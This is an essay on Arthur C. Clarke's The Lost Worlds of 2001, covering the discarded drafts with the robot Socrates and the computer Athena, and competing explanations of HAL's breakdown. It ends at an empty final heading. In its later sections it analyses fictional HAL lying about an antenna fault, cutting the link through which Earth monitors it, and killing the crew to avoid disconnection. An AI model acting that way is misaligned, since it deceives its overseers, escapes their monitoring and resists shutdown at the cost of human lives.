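# Arthur C. Clarke's The Lost Worlds of 2001 and the drafts behind HAL

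## The book, the film and how the story was written

*The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972) is a book by the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke about the writing of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a story he developed with the American film director Stanley Kubrick between 1964 and 1968. The finished story appeared in 1968 as Kubrick's film and Clarke's novel. In both, scientists dig up an ancient alien object on the Moon, and a spaceship called Discovery sets out for the outer planets. On the way, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills all but one of the crew.

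Viewers and readers have argued ever since about why HAL does this. Clarke's book is relevant because it contains chapters he wrote and discarded while the computer character was still changing. In those chapters the machine is first a walking robot called Socrates and later a ship's computer called Athena.

### Contents and publication

New American Library published the book in the United States in January 1972 as a 240-page Signet paperback priced at $1.25, according to the book's entry in the online bibliography Author Wars. Sidgwick & Jackson published a British edition the same year. Author Wars notes that the last chapter is dated 31 December 1970 from Colombo, in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where Clarke lived. By then the earliest drafts were more than six years old, and the film was already famous.

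Most of the book is fiction. *Continue down your mistaken path*, a review on the film site The Solute, puts the diary entries and chapter introductions at no more than a fifth of the whole. The rest is one old short story and the discarded chapters, which were previously unpublished. These chapters begin with "View from the Year 2000", the original opening. The next four are set in prehistoric Africa, where an alien explorer named Clindar teaches an ape-man to use a club. Seven more cover the preparations for the voyage, and fourteen cover the voyage and the arrival at Jupiter. The last group is set beyond the Star Gate, the aliens' passage to other stars. Between these groups, Clarke explains what he and Kubrick were trying to do and quotes from the log he kept at the time. Scholars use the book as a primary source, and Robert Poole's *Myth of Progress* lists it among the principal printed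 sources on the film.

The short story is "The Sentinel", which Clarke wrote over Christmas 1948 for a BBC competition, where it did not place. A geologist exploring the Moon in 1996 sees a glint on a mountain, climbs up to it and finds a small crystal pyramid behind an invisible shield. After twenty years of trying, people break the shield with atomic power and destroy the machine inside. The narrator guesses too late that visitors from the stars had left it to signal for as long as nobody disturbed it, so that they would know from its silence when a species from Earth had learned to cross space. The finished *2001* keeps the idea of an alien alarm on the Moon but has the object buried, and it uses very little else from the story.

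### How Clarke and Kubrick worked

Kubrick first wrote to Clarke in the spring of 1964, proposing in a two-page letter "doing the proverbial 'really good' science fiction movie" (quoted in the Publishers Weekly review of Michael Benson's production history *Space Odyssey*). They met on 22 April at Trader Vic's, a restaurant in New York. By early May they had settled on "The Sentinel", and on 28 May Clarke sold it to Kubrick with five other stories. They first planned to end with the discovery of the alien object, after a series of adventures on the Moon and the planets. Over the following months they moved the discovery to the beginning and dropped the five other stories, so they had to invent nearly everything that followed.

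Kubrick suggested that he and Clarke write a complete novel first, with the screen in mind, and then take the script from it. Films usually start from an existing novel or an original screenplay. Clarke explains that a screenplay has to specify everything in tedious detail, whereas a novel would leave their imaginations free. The novel would also produce far more background than any film could use, but Kubrick didn't consider this a waste, since he thought a director ought to know a larger world than the one in his script. Banks and studios also wanted to see a fairly full treatment before they provided any money.

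The discarded chapters come largely from this draft novel. Clarke and Kubrick meant to write more than they needed, so a scene's absence from the film does not by itself show that either man had come to think its ideas were wrong.

Clarke and Kubrick planned to finish the novel before writing the script, but the plan soon broke down. Towards the end they were writing both at once, and changes to one led to changes in the other. Clarke made some of his last revisions after watching footage of scenes that Kubrick had based on earlier versions of the same chapters. Clarke came to feel that both works should carry both names, with his first on the novel and Kubrick's first on the film.

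The design of the alien object shows how the novel and the film influenced each other. In the drafts it is a black tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The art department built models of it, but they never looked right and might have reminded audiences of Egypt. Kubrick considered a transparent cube, then obtained a three-ton block of clear plastic, disliked that too, and replaced it with the black slab of the film. Clarke kept changing his text to match, and sometimes described a version before the props were made. In June 1966 Kubrick sent him nine pages of comments on the manuscript, in which he asked for a black block in the novel as well. Clarke did not make that change, and the object that the ape-men meet in the published novel is transparent. Kubrick also complained that one scene lacked magic. He proposed that the ape-men, passing an elephant's skeleton they had seen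 many times, should feel drawn to the bones and begin to swing them. A version of that proposal became one of the best-known scenes in the film.

The dates come from the log. On 20 June 1964 Clarke finished the opening chapter and started on what he called the robot sequence. At Christmas he gave Kubrick what he thought was the end of the novel, but he later admitted that they had only a rough draft of the first two-thirds. It stopped as the hero, the astronaut Bowman, entered the Star Gate, and they had only the vaguest idea of what he would find there. The draft was still enough for Kubrick to make a deal with the studio MGM and the widescreen company Cinerama. Through the spring of 1965 Kubrick and Clarke kept revising and repeatedly threw out whole sections they had once thought final.

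Shooting began on 29 December 1965 at Shepperton Studios, near London, on a huge set of the excavated pit on the Moon. Clarke did not complete a first draft of the closing chapters until 17 January 1966. By April he considered the novel finished, but Kubrick disagreed. That summer Kubrick refused to sign the contract, although the publisher, Delacorte, had already set the book in type.

The film opened on 2 April 1968 at the Uptown Theater in Washington. The Space Review's 2018 review of Benson's *Space Odyssey* repeats the actor Gary Lockwood's memory of people "just streaming out" of that showing. The novel was supposed to come before the script, but New American Library published it that summer, some months after the film opened.

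### HAL in the film and in the novel

In the film, Discovery is bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation, a drugged sleep in which machines keep them alive. HAL runs the ship and talks with the crew. It questions Bowman about the odd secrecy surrounding the mission, then breaks off to predict the failure of the AE-35 unit, which keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth. Bowman goes out in a space pod, a one-man craft, and brings the unit in. Tests show nothing wrong with it. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the unit back to see whether it fails. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they believe HAL cannot hear them. They agree to disconnect the computer if the unit keeps working, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

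Poole goes out to refit the unit. HAL uses Poole's pod to attack him, and he drifts into space without air. Bowman takes another pod to recover him, and while he is away HAL switches off the life support of the three sleepers. It then refuses to let Bowman back in. He forces his way through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions piece by piece, while HAL pleads with him and finally sings a song that its first instructor taught it. A recording then starts to play in which Heywood Floyd, an official, explains the mission's purpose, and Bowman learns that HAL alone had known it during the voyage.

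The novel has the same outline as the film, but several events happen differently. The destination is a moon of Saturn. HAL reports the fault during a birthday message to Poole from his family, and Poole, rather than Bowman, goes out to exchange the unit. Controllers on Earth instruct the two astronauts to disconnect HAL if it predicts a second failure, whereas in the film the astronauts come up with the idea in private.

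Poole is outside replacing the unit again when his pod accelerates into him and crushes him. Bowman stays aboard. He is not certain that HAL was responsible, and he decides to wake the three sleepers. HAL refuses to cooperate until Bowman threatens to disconnect it. HAL then appears to give in, but it opens the airlocks as Bowman begins to revive the others, and the loss of air kills all three. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter, finds a spacesuit and shuts down all of HAL except the functions that keep the ship running. He has to restore contact with Earth himself before he can learn the purpose of the mission.

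These changes alter what HAL is responding to. In the novel, the sleepers die just after Bowman has threatened HAL directly. In the film, he has made no such threat when they die, and HAL is responding only to the conversation it lip-read. The novel also attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its duty to report information accurately and its orders to conceal the mission's purpose, while the film never gives an explicit reason.

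### The book as evidence

Clarke selected everything in the 1972 book. He printed only part of the scenes set before the voyage, and says he left out "thousands of words of description and characterization". He also chose the log entries, and says that from the spring of 1965 events moved too fast for him to record more than a small fraction of them. Kubrick appears only where Clarke quotes him. Clarke reproduces twelve of the thirty-seven paragraphs in Kubrick's memorandum of June 1966, for instance, and omits the compliments out of modesty. A scene or idea missing from the book may therefore never have been written, or Clarke may not have thought it worth printing.

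Clarke also changed the order of the chapters. The four African chapters were originally numbered 35 to 38 because he and Kubrick had planned them as a flashback. He moved them to the front to match the published novel, and he had forgotten the flashback altogether until he noticed the old numbering. Time was not the only reason, since as early as July 1966 he wrote in his log that he could hardly remember some versions of the book.

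The chapters are undated and clearly do not all belong to one version. In "Man and Robot" the visitor who inspects the robot is Senator Floyd, a politician whose committee hears evidence from scientists. Three chapters later, in "Universe", the man behind a disputed passage in an educational film is Dr Heywood Floyd, and by "Midnight, Washington" he is clearly an astronomer. The two Floyds could be different men with the same surname, but the propulsion expert Hunter is one man with two first names. He is William when the summons to the mission interrupts his holiday on the Queensland coast, and Paul at the farewell party in Washington, where his companion is an Australian and another guest mentions his business in Queensland. His job also changes, from one of Bowman's two understudies in "Ancestral Voices" to a full member of the crew in the next chapter. The hero himself is Alex Bowman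 in the log for 17 August 1964 but David in the printed chapters.

A few chapters can be roughly dated. The robot sequence that Clarke began in June 1964 is presumably "Man and Robot", and he finished "Universe" on 2 May 1965, so more than ten months may separate the chapter with the senator from the one with the doctor. In a note, Clarke says he wrote the chapter about William Hunter while astronomers were discovering that Mercury does not keep one face towards the Sun, which was in 1965. He dates the chapter about Paul Hunter to four years before a White House dinner for the first men to fly around the Moon, which means late 1964. If both hints are right, William is the later name, although his chapter comes first in the book.

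The order of the chapters in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* is a poor guide to the order in which Clarke wrote them, because he could bring back an old chapter, with new passages in it, at almost any stage. In his log for 2 May 1965, he was pleased to find how much material he thought he had abandoned "fits in perfectly after all". Where the sequence of ideas matters, a dated one-line log entry is better evidence than a chapter's place in the contents list.

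## Socrates and Athena, the machines of the early drafts

The earliest machine in the drafts is Socrates, formally Autonomous Mobile Explorer 5, which appears in "Man and Robot". Senator Floyd and several other members of Congress visit a laboratory at the company General Robotics to see the robot. Its chief designer, Bruno Forster, wants to convince them that a machine can look after sleeping astronauts on flights to the outer planets.

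### Socrates and the oxygen test

Socrates is roughly the size and shape of a man but has no head. It walks on two sprung metal legs with circular pads for feet. Its body is a plain cylinder full of electronics, with an open frame of sensors on top. A camera with four wide-angle lenses lets it see in every direction at once. The right arm ends in a three-fingered hand that can rotate continuously, and the left arm ends in a combination tool that includes a corkscrew and a beer-can opener.

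Socrates has Forster's voice and accent but composes its own sentences. It misunderstands about 2 per cent of the words people say to it, or 5 per cent if Forster keeps his pipe in his mouth. Forster's staff like to plant jokes in its memory, and one of these makes it ask him what life is at the start of the chapter. On another occasion, it greeted a group of directors' wives with a plea for a twenty-hour week and called its designer Dr Bruno Frankenstein.

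Some of Socrates' behaviour is unplanned. Before addressing the visitors, it glances round at them as a human speaker might, and Forster knows that no one programmed it to. It often does a little dance when someone switches it on after a long shutdown, and early in its development it threw near-human tantrums. These habits appear as its learning circuits work through an almost infinite number of combinations. The engineers blank out the unsuitable ones and occasionally find a useful one. Forster tells a congressman that Socrates is in some ways no more intelligent than a bright monkey, though it can learn almost without limit and never gets bored.

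This half-understood machine looks after two astronauts, Whitehead and Kaminski, who lie inside a twenty-foot mock-up of a space capsule. Drugs and electric currents have kept them in hibernation for 142 days, which cuts their need for food and oxygen by 90 per cent. Socrates explains the project to the visiting congressmen, swaps the tool on its left arm for a padded five-fingered hand, and goes in through the airlock for its daily check. It tests the instrument panels, leans over the sleepers and gently checks their helmets and sensors. The congressmen, watching on television screens, are tense until it straightens up. McBurney of New York says he would not care to sleep for months with "only a robot nursemaid", and asks whether it is safe.

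Forster replies that his staff, outside the capsule, monitor the robot's every movement. If anything goes wrong they can press a stop button, which nobody has yet had to do. Then he offers a demonstration. He asks Socrates through a microphone for its operating mode, and it answers that it is on independent mode, meaning that it is acting without outside command. Forster says a silent prayer and orders it to switch off all the oxygen systems. Socrates stands still for probably no more than a second, as if paralysed by indecision, then answers, "Order rejected. Law-one violation."

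Forster sighs with relief, because "the circuits weren't foolproof yet, and he had been taking a chance". He doesn't tell the congressmen this, but smiles and remarks that the robot is well trained. The test is therefore less reassuring to the reader than to the visitors. The safeguard worked, but its designer had not been sure it would, and he tested it on two unconscious men in front of politicians he hoped to impress.

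The law appears on a grimy notice on the laboratory wall. It is the first of the three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for his stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. Forster's instruction about the oxygen is an order, but obeying it would endanger the sleepers, so the First Law overrides the Second.

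Forster is modest about the scheme. His team has not got as far as the Third Law. He admits that it may sometimes be hard to decide whether an act violates the First Law or the Second, and he points out that a robot policeman would need different instructions from a robot nurse. His test was also an easy case, in which a single order would cause obvious harm. Socrates passed it in independent mode. It can also work under central control, but the chapter does not show what it would have done in that mode.

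Although he is nervous, Forster is on the robot's side. He thinks of such machines as a new species that will soon design its own successors and pursue goals that people might never understand. At the end of the chapter, he hopes that robots will still be friendly once they can outthink their creators. At the astronauts' farewell party in "Midnight, Washington", Kaminski similarly predicts a purely electronic intelligence, and his fellow astronaut Whitehead draws the alien pyramid from the Moon to show what one might look like.

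### Athena at work

In the chapters about the voyage, the machine is Athena, which is part of the ship. Athena does the job that Forster had in mind for robots like Socrates, running a spacecraft and attending to its sleeping crew, but it has no body. It speaks in a "cool, soprano voice" and shows its results on display panels.

When Discovery leaves Earth orbit, Bowman and Kaminski sit at the controls with little to do. Athena measures the ship's speed, checks it every second against radar on Earth, and makes corrections too small for the men to feel. It announces when the ship is moving fast enough to escape the Earth and, three hours later, the Sun. After eight hours it shuts down the engines and reports that Jupiter is 219 days and five hours away. The men are there in case something happens outside the computer's experience or programming.

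On the tenth day, four of the six astronauts go into hibernation, leaving Bowman and Whitehead awake. Athena can run the whole ship, so all six could sleep if everything went according to plan. The planners want one man awake because something unexpected is bound to happen in seven months, and a second to keep the first sane.

About five months later, Whitehead is outside in a space pod when its throttle jams at full thrust. Pulling the main fuse has no effect, so he uses the steering jets to turn the pod round and make the engine act as a brake. The pod slows, reverses and comes back towards Discovery, but he still cannot shut off the engine. He narrowly misses the windows of the control deck and hits something out of Bowman's sight. When the fuel runs out, the pod is moving away at 360 miles an hour, and Whitehead has oxygen for about five hours.

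Bowman wants to go after Whitehead in another pod. He could catch up, but by then both pods would be several hundred miles from the ship and still receding at 530 feet a second. He would have to cancel that speed before he could start back, and with Whitehead's extra weight he would not have the fuel to get home. Discovery cannot help, because its engines take more than a day to start. Both men have already guessed the answer when Bowman gives the figures to Athena, which replies "IMPOSSIBLE". For a moment he wants to hammer on the display panels, but he reflects that it is stupid to be angry at the laws of mathematics.

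Whitehead thinks the pod's heater failed in the shadow of the ship, the cold cracked a pipe, and leaking propellant froze on the controls. He says he is going outside to check, and Bowman never hears from him again. In the finished film HAL uses a pod to kill an astronaut, but in this draft the pod is faulty, and nothing in the scene suggests that Athena caused the accident.

The collision has also torn off the long-range antenna, so Bowman cannot ask Earth for advice. He decides to wake Poole, the ship's doctor. Clarke writes that Athena will carry out the automatic revival with "superhuman infallibility". The computer switches off the current that keeps Poole asleep and injects a stimulant. Poole opens his eyes, but Athena reports an abnormal heartbeat and recommends another injection, which Bowman gives him. Poole says goodbye and his heart fails. Athena announces that it will be necessary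 to replace him with "a spare unit", and Bowman yells at it to shut up as he clamps an oxygen mask on the dying man.

That announcement is the most chilling thing Athena says in the chapters about the voyage. Athena treats a dead colleague as a broken component, although it had recommended medical treatment for him moments earlier. Bowman wonders whether Poole was unlucky or the revival process has a fault that will kill the other sleepers too. He does not suspect Athena, and he later revives the remaining three safely. The survivors never learn whether Poole died from a random failure or because his body had lost its tolerance for hibernation.

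### The order Athena refuses

*Arthur C. Clarke, The Lost Worlds of 2001*, a post on a personal blog (mmcirvin, 2023), calls the artificial intelligence of these drafts "generally helpful", which fairly describes most of what Athena does. But in "Alone", the chapter after Poole's death, the computer and its captain openly clash.

With Athena's help, Bowman has calculated that he can fetch the drifting antenna. The flight will take five hours each way, and the pod carries oxygen for twelve, which leaves two hours for the work. He takes Poole's body for burial in space, gets into the pod and orders Athena to start the airlock pumps. An alarm sounds, and Athena tells him, "Order violates Directive Fifteen," and asks him to cancel or amend the order. The directive forbids him to leave the ship when there is no deputy commander to take over, and he cannot open the airlock without Athena.

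Bowman knows that he should have remembered the rule. Whitehead told him only hours earlier that he could not leave the ship, and Bowman answered that Athena could handle things. But he is also angry that Athena spent almost an hour analysing with him whether the trip was physically possible, and did not mention the directive forbidding it until he gave the order. The narrator blames this on the lack of initiative in even the most advanced computers.

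Bowman gets his way by reprogramming Athena. He is a cybernetics expert, and an earlier chapter mentions that he helped to design the control systems of another spaceship. He consults Athena's logic diagrams, decides which steps he can cut, checks for unwanted side effects and runs the new program several times. This takes more than an hour, but he does not dare to rush, because if he makes a mistake, Athena might let him out and then "not allow him to return". In the film HAL does refuse to let Bowman back in, but in this draft the cause would be a programming error.

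Athena now opens the airlock without protest. The delay has cut Bowman's working time to about an hour, and he wastes most of it. He is exhausted, and watching the spinning antenna makes him violently dizzy. When he grabs it, the pod starts to tumble and he has to let go. Athena counts down the minutes until he must leave. On the way back he orders Athena to wake him in three hours and goes to sleep. When he reaches the ship, the airlock is open.

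Athena's refusal delayed Bowman when he badly needed time. But the rule was reasonable, since he was worn out and had little practice with a pod, and three sleeping men were depending on the ship. Athena showed no sign of wanting anything for itself, and it did not resist when Bowman changed its program. Socrates also refused an order because of a built-in rule, but Forster was delighted because he had been hoping for a refusal, whereas Bowman wanted to get out of the ship.

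Athena causes no more trouble as the survivors explore Jupiter's small inner moon. Kaminski spends hours considering ways to approach it, and Athena computes the orbits in seconds. He also searches the star maps in Athena's memory for the strange constellations he has photographed through the Star Gate, but finds no match. Later, with the other three back in hibernation, Bowman is watching a baseball game from Earth when Athena sounds the collision alarm and replaces the picture with a radar display. One of the ship's probes has come back through the Star Gate.

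Bowman takes this as an invitation and leaves in a pod. Nobody else is awake, which is the situation Directive Fifteen was meant to cover, yet "Last Message" mentions no objection from Athena. Bowman's revised program may still be running, or Clarke may have forgotten the directive or written the two chapters for different versions of the story.

### Watching the crew

The mission's planners worry far more about the astronauts than about the computer. In "The Question", shortly before departure, Bowman lies on an operating table under electrically induced hypnosis, with only the project manager, Lester Chapman, and the chief medical officer, Dr Giroux, in the room. Chapman reminds him that he will be away for at least five years and may never come back, and asks whether he really wants to go. If Bowman has fears he cannot handle, he can withdraw, and a medical cover story will protect him.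 Bowman answers that he is going to Jupiter. Chapman has already instructed him to forget the question and the answer.

The other five give similar answers, and none of them knows that anyone asked. Only a handful of people know about the test, which would be useless if the astronauts expected it. It offers each man an honourable way out, but Chapman is also thinking of the billions of dollars at stake. In this version of the story, the crew and the public both know the mission's purpose, but the planners keep their doubts about the astronauts secret from them.

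The surveillance continues on board. At the last meeting before hibernation, Bowman asks whether anyone objects to going ahead. Poole, who has orders the others don't know about, is watching Bowman and Whitehead for signs of disturbance. The planners are worried about "break-off", a dangerously pleasant feeling of detachment from ordinary life that can develop during long isolation. Divers have swum away from their bases without breathing gear, and astronauts have ignored plain warnings from their instruments. Clarke remarks in the chapter that any man needs a back-up at least as badly as Athena does.

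Poole is an odd choice of watchman. At the farewell party, Floyd says that Poole takes too many risks with himself, has nearly drowned twice while testing artificial lungs, and has hibernated more times than Floyd can count. Poole also helped set most of the psychological tests he passed.

The planners do not trust machines completely. Forster's staff watch Socrates all the time, and the astronauts are supposed to step in if Athena meets something it was not programmed for. The planners worry that Athena will be unprepared, but nobody seems to fear that it will turn against the crew.

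### From Athena to HAL

Clarke's log shows that he began the robot sequence on 20 June 1964. On 6 August he wrote that Kubrick had suggested they "make the computer female and call her Athena". The wording implies that the story already had a computer by then, so Athena may have begun as a separate machine rather than as a new version of Socrates. In his later commentary, though, Clarke treats Socrates, Athena and HAL as names for one character, and observes that HAL "lost mobility but gained enormously in intelligence" as the writing went on. The chapters support this at least as far as Athena, which can fly a ship to Jupiter but cannot leave its place, whereas Socrates can walk but is in some ways no cleverer than a monkey.

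Clarke does not explain in his log why Kubrick chose the name. Athena, the Greek goddess of wisdom, protects Odysseus in Homer's *Odyssey*, so the name would suit a computer that looks after a voyager. But Kubrick chose the title *2001: A Space Odyssey* eight months later, in April 1965, so the Homeric connection may be an accident.

The change to HAL is harder to date. On 3 May 1965 Clarke finished a first draft of what he called the runaway antenna sequence, which probably corresponds to the chapters about Whitehead's accident and Bowman's attempt to recover the antenna. Those chapters call the computer Athena. The name HAL first appears in the printed log on 15 March 1966. If the chapters date from May 1965, the name changed at some point in the next ten months.

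No entry records the decision, and Clarke does not explain in his chapter "The Birth of HAL" why the computer received a male name and voice. The Register's *2001* (2018), an article on the film's influence, speculates that audiences would have found it much more disturbing to watch a mother figure try to kill the crew, but this is not evidence of what Kubrick or Clarke intended. The idea of a male voice was not new, since Socrates had spoken with Forster's.

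Each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM, and many people have assumed that the film was mocking the computer company. Clarke calls this an "annoying and persistent myth". He says that HAL stands for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", and that he and Kubrick would have changed the name if they had noticed, because IBM had helped them a good deal. He puts the odds against the coincidence at 17,576 to 1, the number of possible three-letter combinations. That would be right only if they had picked the letters at random. There are considerably fewer short male names that an actor could say aloud, so the coincidence is less remarkable than Clarke suggests.

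His other arguments are weaker. The full form of the name proves little, because writers often choose a name first and then find words to fit it. IBM's help would have discouraged Clarke from insulting the company, but it would also have given him a reason to deny an insult. Clarke is also answering for Kubrick, who had suggested the computer's previous name.

The Register reports a long-standing suspicion that Kubrick alluded to IBM on purpose. It also notes that an IBM 704 computer sang "Daisy Bell" in a synthesised voice in 1961, and that HAL sings the same song as Bowman disconnects it. Even if the song was a deliberate reference to that machine, it would not show that HAL's name came from the company's initials.

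## Three explanations of HAL's breakdown

Athena, the ship's computer in the discarded chapters, gets in Bowman's way once, and he fixes the problem by changing its program, whereas HAL kills four of the five men aboard Discovery. Clarke's explanation is secrecy: HAL broke down because it was ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Kubrick's is fallibility: HAL could not accept evidence that it had made a mistake. A third explanation, from readers of the discarded chapters, is plot. It holds that Clarke and Kubrick made HAL turn on the crew because the middle of the story needed a conflict, and worked out HAL's reason afterwards.

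### An order to conceal

Clarke explains HAL's breakdown in "Need to Know", a short chapter of the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Just after Bowman hears the airlock doors begin to open, Clarke interrupts the action to describe what has been happening in HAL's mind.

HAL exists to carry out its program and has no other desires to distract it. It cannot conceive of making an error on purpose, and even hiding the truth gives it a sense of wrongness that in a person would be guilt. But the planners have ordered it to hide the discovery on the Moon from Bowman and Poole. They have a sensible motive, since both men will be on television all over the world in the first weeks of the flight, and a secret of this size can show in a man's voice and manner. The other three astronauts know the secret, but they are asleep and cannot let it slip. (Eleven chapters earlier Clarke writes that HAL alone knows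 the mission's real purpose, so he may have failed to reconcile two versions.)

The planners kept the secret for reasons of security and national interest, but these mean nothing to HAL, which is aware only of a conflict between truth and concealment. HAL also knows that Bowman and Poole will soon have to learn the secret, and will then discover that it helped to deceive them.

HAL begins to make mistakes, which it would deny "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". Mission Control notices several small irregularities but finds no pattern in them. After the false alarm over the AE-35 unit, HAL predicts that the replacement will fail too. Both predictions concern the antenna through which the controllers monitor HAL's performance. Clarke compares this link to a conscience that HAL can no longer fully obey. HAL is trying to break the link, but would never admit this even to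 itself.

Clarke considers the trouble fairly minor up to this point, and thinks HAL might have coped with it as most people cope with their neuroses. But HAL cannot cope with the threat of disconnection. Mission Control first raises the possibility in a message meant to be reassuring, and says the disconnection would be temporary. After the second prediction, the chief programmer, Dr Simonson, appears on the screen. He blames a programming conflict and starts to read out the steps for disconnecting HAL, but the antenna swings away from Earth and cuts him off. The promise that it would be switched on again means little to HAL, which has never slept and so does not know that one can wake up. It believes it is about to die, so it defends itself. Once the crew are dead, it intends to continue the mission alone, following its orders for an extreme emergency.

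This account does not require HAL to hate people or be ambitious, and each step follows from the one before. It also explains why a reliable computer made a mistake, and why the mistake concerned the antenna rather than, say, the air supply.

HAL's chess games in the novel fit this explanation less well. HAL could beat either astronaut every time, but its programmers have made it lose half its games to protect the men's morale. HAL shows no distress at this deception. Clarke could reply that HAL isn't deceiving anyone at chess, because the astronauts know about the arrangement and only pretend not to, whereas Bowman and Poole do not suspect the secret of the mission.

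Several chapters later Bowman hears Simonson's theory that unconscious guilt drove HAL to cut the link with Earth. Bowman likes to think that HAL never meant to kill Poole. HAL had reported that the second unit had actually failed, and Poole was about to bring it in for testing. If the unit worked, HAL's lie would be obvious, so HAL tried to destroy the evidence and then panicked. Bowman has nearly lost control through panic twice, once in heavy surf as a boy and once in training with a faulty oxygen gauge, and the comparison makes him less bitter.

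Bowman's version differs slightly from the one in "Need to Know", where HAL kills deliberately to save itself. Clarke's characters admit that nobody will ever be certain. But one of the HAL 9000s at Mission Control has developed the same psychosis and is undergoing therapy, which the controllers take as support for Simonson's theory. Presumably they had given the second machine the same conflicting instructions, although Clarke doesn't describe what they did to it.

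### Dr Chandra's diagnosis

Clarke returned to HAL's breakdown fourteen years later in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. A Russian ship takes HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, to the abandoned Discovery, where he repairs the computer. The reader learns his diagnosis secondhand, from a secret memo to Washington in which Heywood Floyd warns that he is no computer specialist.

According to the memo, HAL knew the mission's objectives because it might have to complete the voyage without the crew. It had orders not to reveal them to Bowman or Poole, yet its purpose was to process information "without distortion or concealment". The contradiction produced a psychosis. Chandra calls the condition a Hofstadter-Moebius loop and considers it fairly common in advanced computers that pursue goals on their own. Floyd does not define the term but refers his readers to Professor Hofstadter.

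HAL then became paranoid about the people monitoring it from Earth. It first tried to break the radio link by reporting a fault that did not exist. The lie made its condition worse and brought it into conflict with the astronauts. Floyd can only presume that HAL saw killing them as the solution.

The conflicting orders are the same as in the 1968 novel, but much else has changed. Chandra does not believe that HAL can feel anything like guilt, which was the first sign of trouble in the earlier book. Floyd's memo also leaves out the threat of disconnection, which had turned a manageable neurosis into murder. It explains the breakdown by the contradiction and the lies that followed from it.

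Neither man is a neutral witness. Floyd complains that Chandra is defensive about HAL and not always cooperative. Floyd himself lost his job in Washington over the mission, and he reminds his readers that he objected to the secrecy policy in writing and that his superiors overruled him. Both would rather blame the policy than the machine or the project. Floyd also promises the crew that the same circumstances can never arise again, but he keeps within reach a device that can cut HAL off in a second, and he has not told Chandra about it.

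Chandra's version may appeal to readers who cannot accept a computer with a conscience. A reviewer for Mind Matters (2026) doubts that "a toaster" would develop a conscience, but finds it believable that a robot would decide which of two conflicting orders should take priority. The reviewer thinks Mission Control's directives would probably override HAL's earlier programming. But if HAL could easily rank its orders, it would have no dilemma and no reason to break down. The reviewer also credits this reading to Kubrick, whose best-known statement about the breakdown does not mention orders.

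### A machine that could not be wrong

That statement comes from Joseph Gelmis's interview with Kubrick, published in *The Film Director as Superstar* and based on meetings in 1968 and letters that continued through 1969. Gelmis asked why the computer was more emotional than the human beings. Kubrick replied that HAL was the central character of that part of the film. He had wanted people to think about sharing a planet with machines that were at least as intelligent as themselves and had the same emotional potential. He said HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not face the evidence that it was fallible.

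Kubrick added that most advanced computer theorists believed a machine more intelligent than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy. Such a machine, he said, could become as hard to understand as a person and could have a nervous breakdown. On this view, an ordinary mistake could have been enough to make HAL go wrong, even on an ordinary voyage with no secret to keep.

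Kubrick did not name the theorists. He may have meant two of the film's advisers, the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good. In the invented history of Clarke's novel, the two men show in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains automatically. Clarke adds that the workings of such a brain would be far too complex for anyone to understand, but he does not credit either man with predicting that it would have emotions or break down. Kubrick's word "inevitable" therefore has little support, and he did not explain why learning from experience should make a machine envious. His account of HAL can still be right, since a film-maker can give a fictional computer whatever psychology he likes.

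Several moments in the film support him. In an exchange early in the voyage, quoted in Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)*, a television interviewer tells Bowman that HAL seemed proud of its "accuracy and perfection". Bowman replies that HAL acts as if it had emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* connects Kubrick's remark with HAL's claim that no computer of its kind has ever made an error. When tests find no fault in the AE-35 unit, HAL blames human error.

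The timing of the first murder also fits. HAL knows that the astronauts will disconnect it if the refitted unit keeps working, and it attacks Poole before the test can prove HAL wrong. A working unit would threaten both HAL's life and its reputation, so the scene cannot show which mattered more.

Kubrick's explanation accounts for HAL's reaction to the mistake but not for the mistake itself, and the film offers no other cause. It is also unclear why wounded pride would lead HAL to kill three sleeping men who knew nothing about the antenna. HAL's pleading at the end is another difficulty, because HAL admits to having made "some very poor decisions recently". If HAL means this, it can accept its own fallibility. Shmoop takes the speech as a desperate attempt to avoid disconnection, in which case it is weak evidence of what HAL believes.

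Kubrick may still have accepted the secrecy explanation, even though the film never states it. Gelmis reports that the film had a narrator in its early stages, and that Kubrick gradually cut all the narration. The Solute describes the revisions as a "process of purification", with Kubrick removing all but the most basic events and Clarke acting as the "compulsive explainer". Kubrick told Gelmis that a novel inevitably explains more than a film. He kept the recording that reveals what HAL knew and HAL's questions about the mission's secrecy. A viewer can infer Clarke's explanation from these, but no character in the film does so.

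### The needs of the story

mmcirvin, the blogger who found the early machines generally helpful, draws a conclusion from this about HAL. Clarke was not a writer who naturally turned to stories of heroes and villains, and the discarded chapters show what he wrote when left to himself. There the danger comes from accidents, and the computer is at worst an obstacle. In mmcirvin's view the struggle with HAL was a late addition, absent through most of the story's development. The blogger suspects, without claiming to be sure, that Clarke would not have written it that way without Kubrick.

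Kubrick's account of HAL's dramatic role makes this more plausible. He told Gelmis that HAL "took all the initiatives" and caused all the problems in that part of the film. In the drafts, nobody causes the accidents. Making the computer responsible gives the same stretch of the voyage a single opponent and a single line of suspense. A director would have good reason to want that, whatever he thought about the psychology of computers.

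The blogger mmcirvin, however, argues for only one part of the plot explanation, that the conflict came late and probably owed something to Kubrick. This does not establish the other part, that the writers chose the murders first and looked for a motive afterwards. They could have been thinking about a computer that has to keep a secret, and realised that it might become dangerous. mmcirvin even sees the seed of HAL in Athena's refusal to let Bowman leave the ship, which would make the conflict less of a break with the earlier drafts. To settle the matter, one would need to know whether the secret or the killing entered the story first.

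### How far the explanations agree

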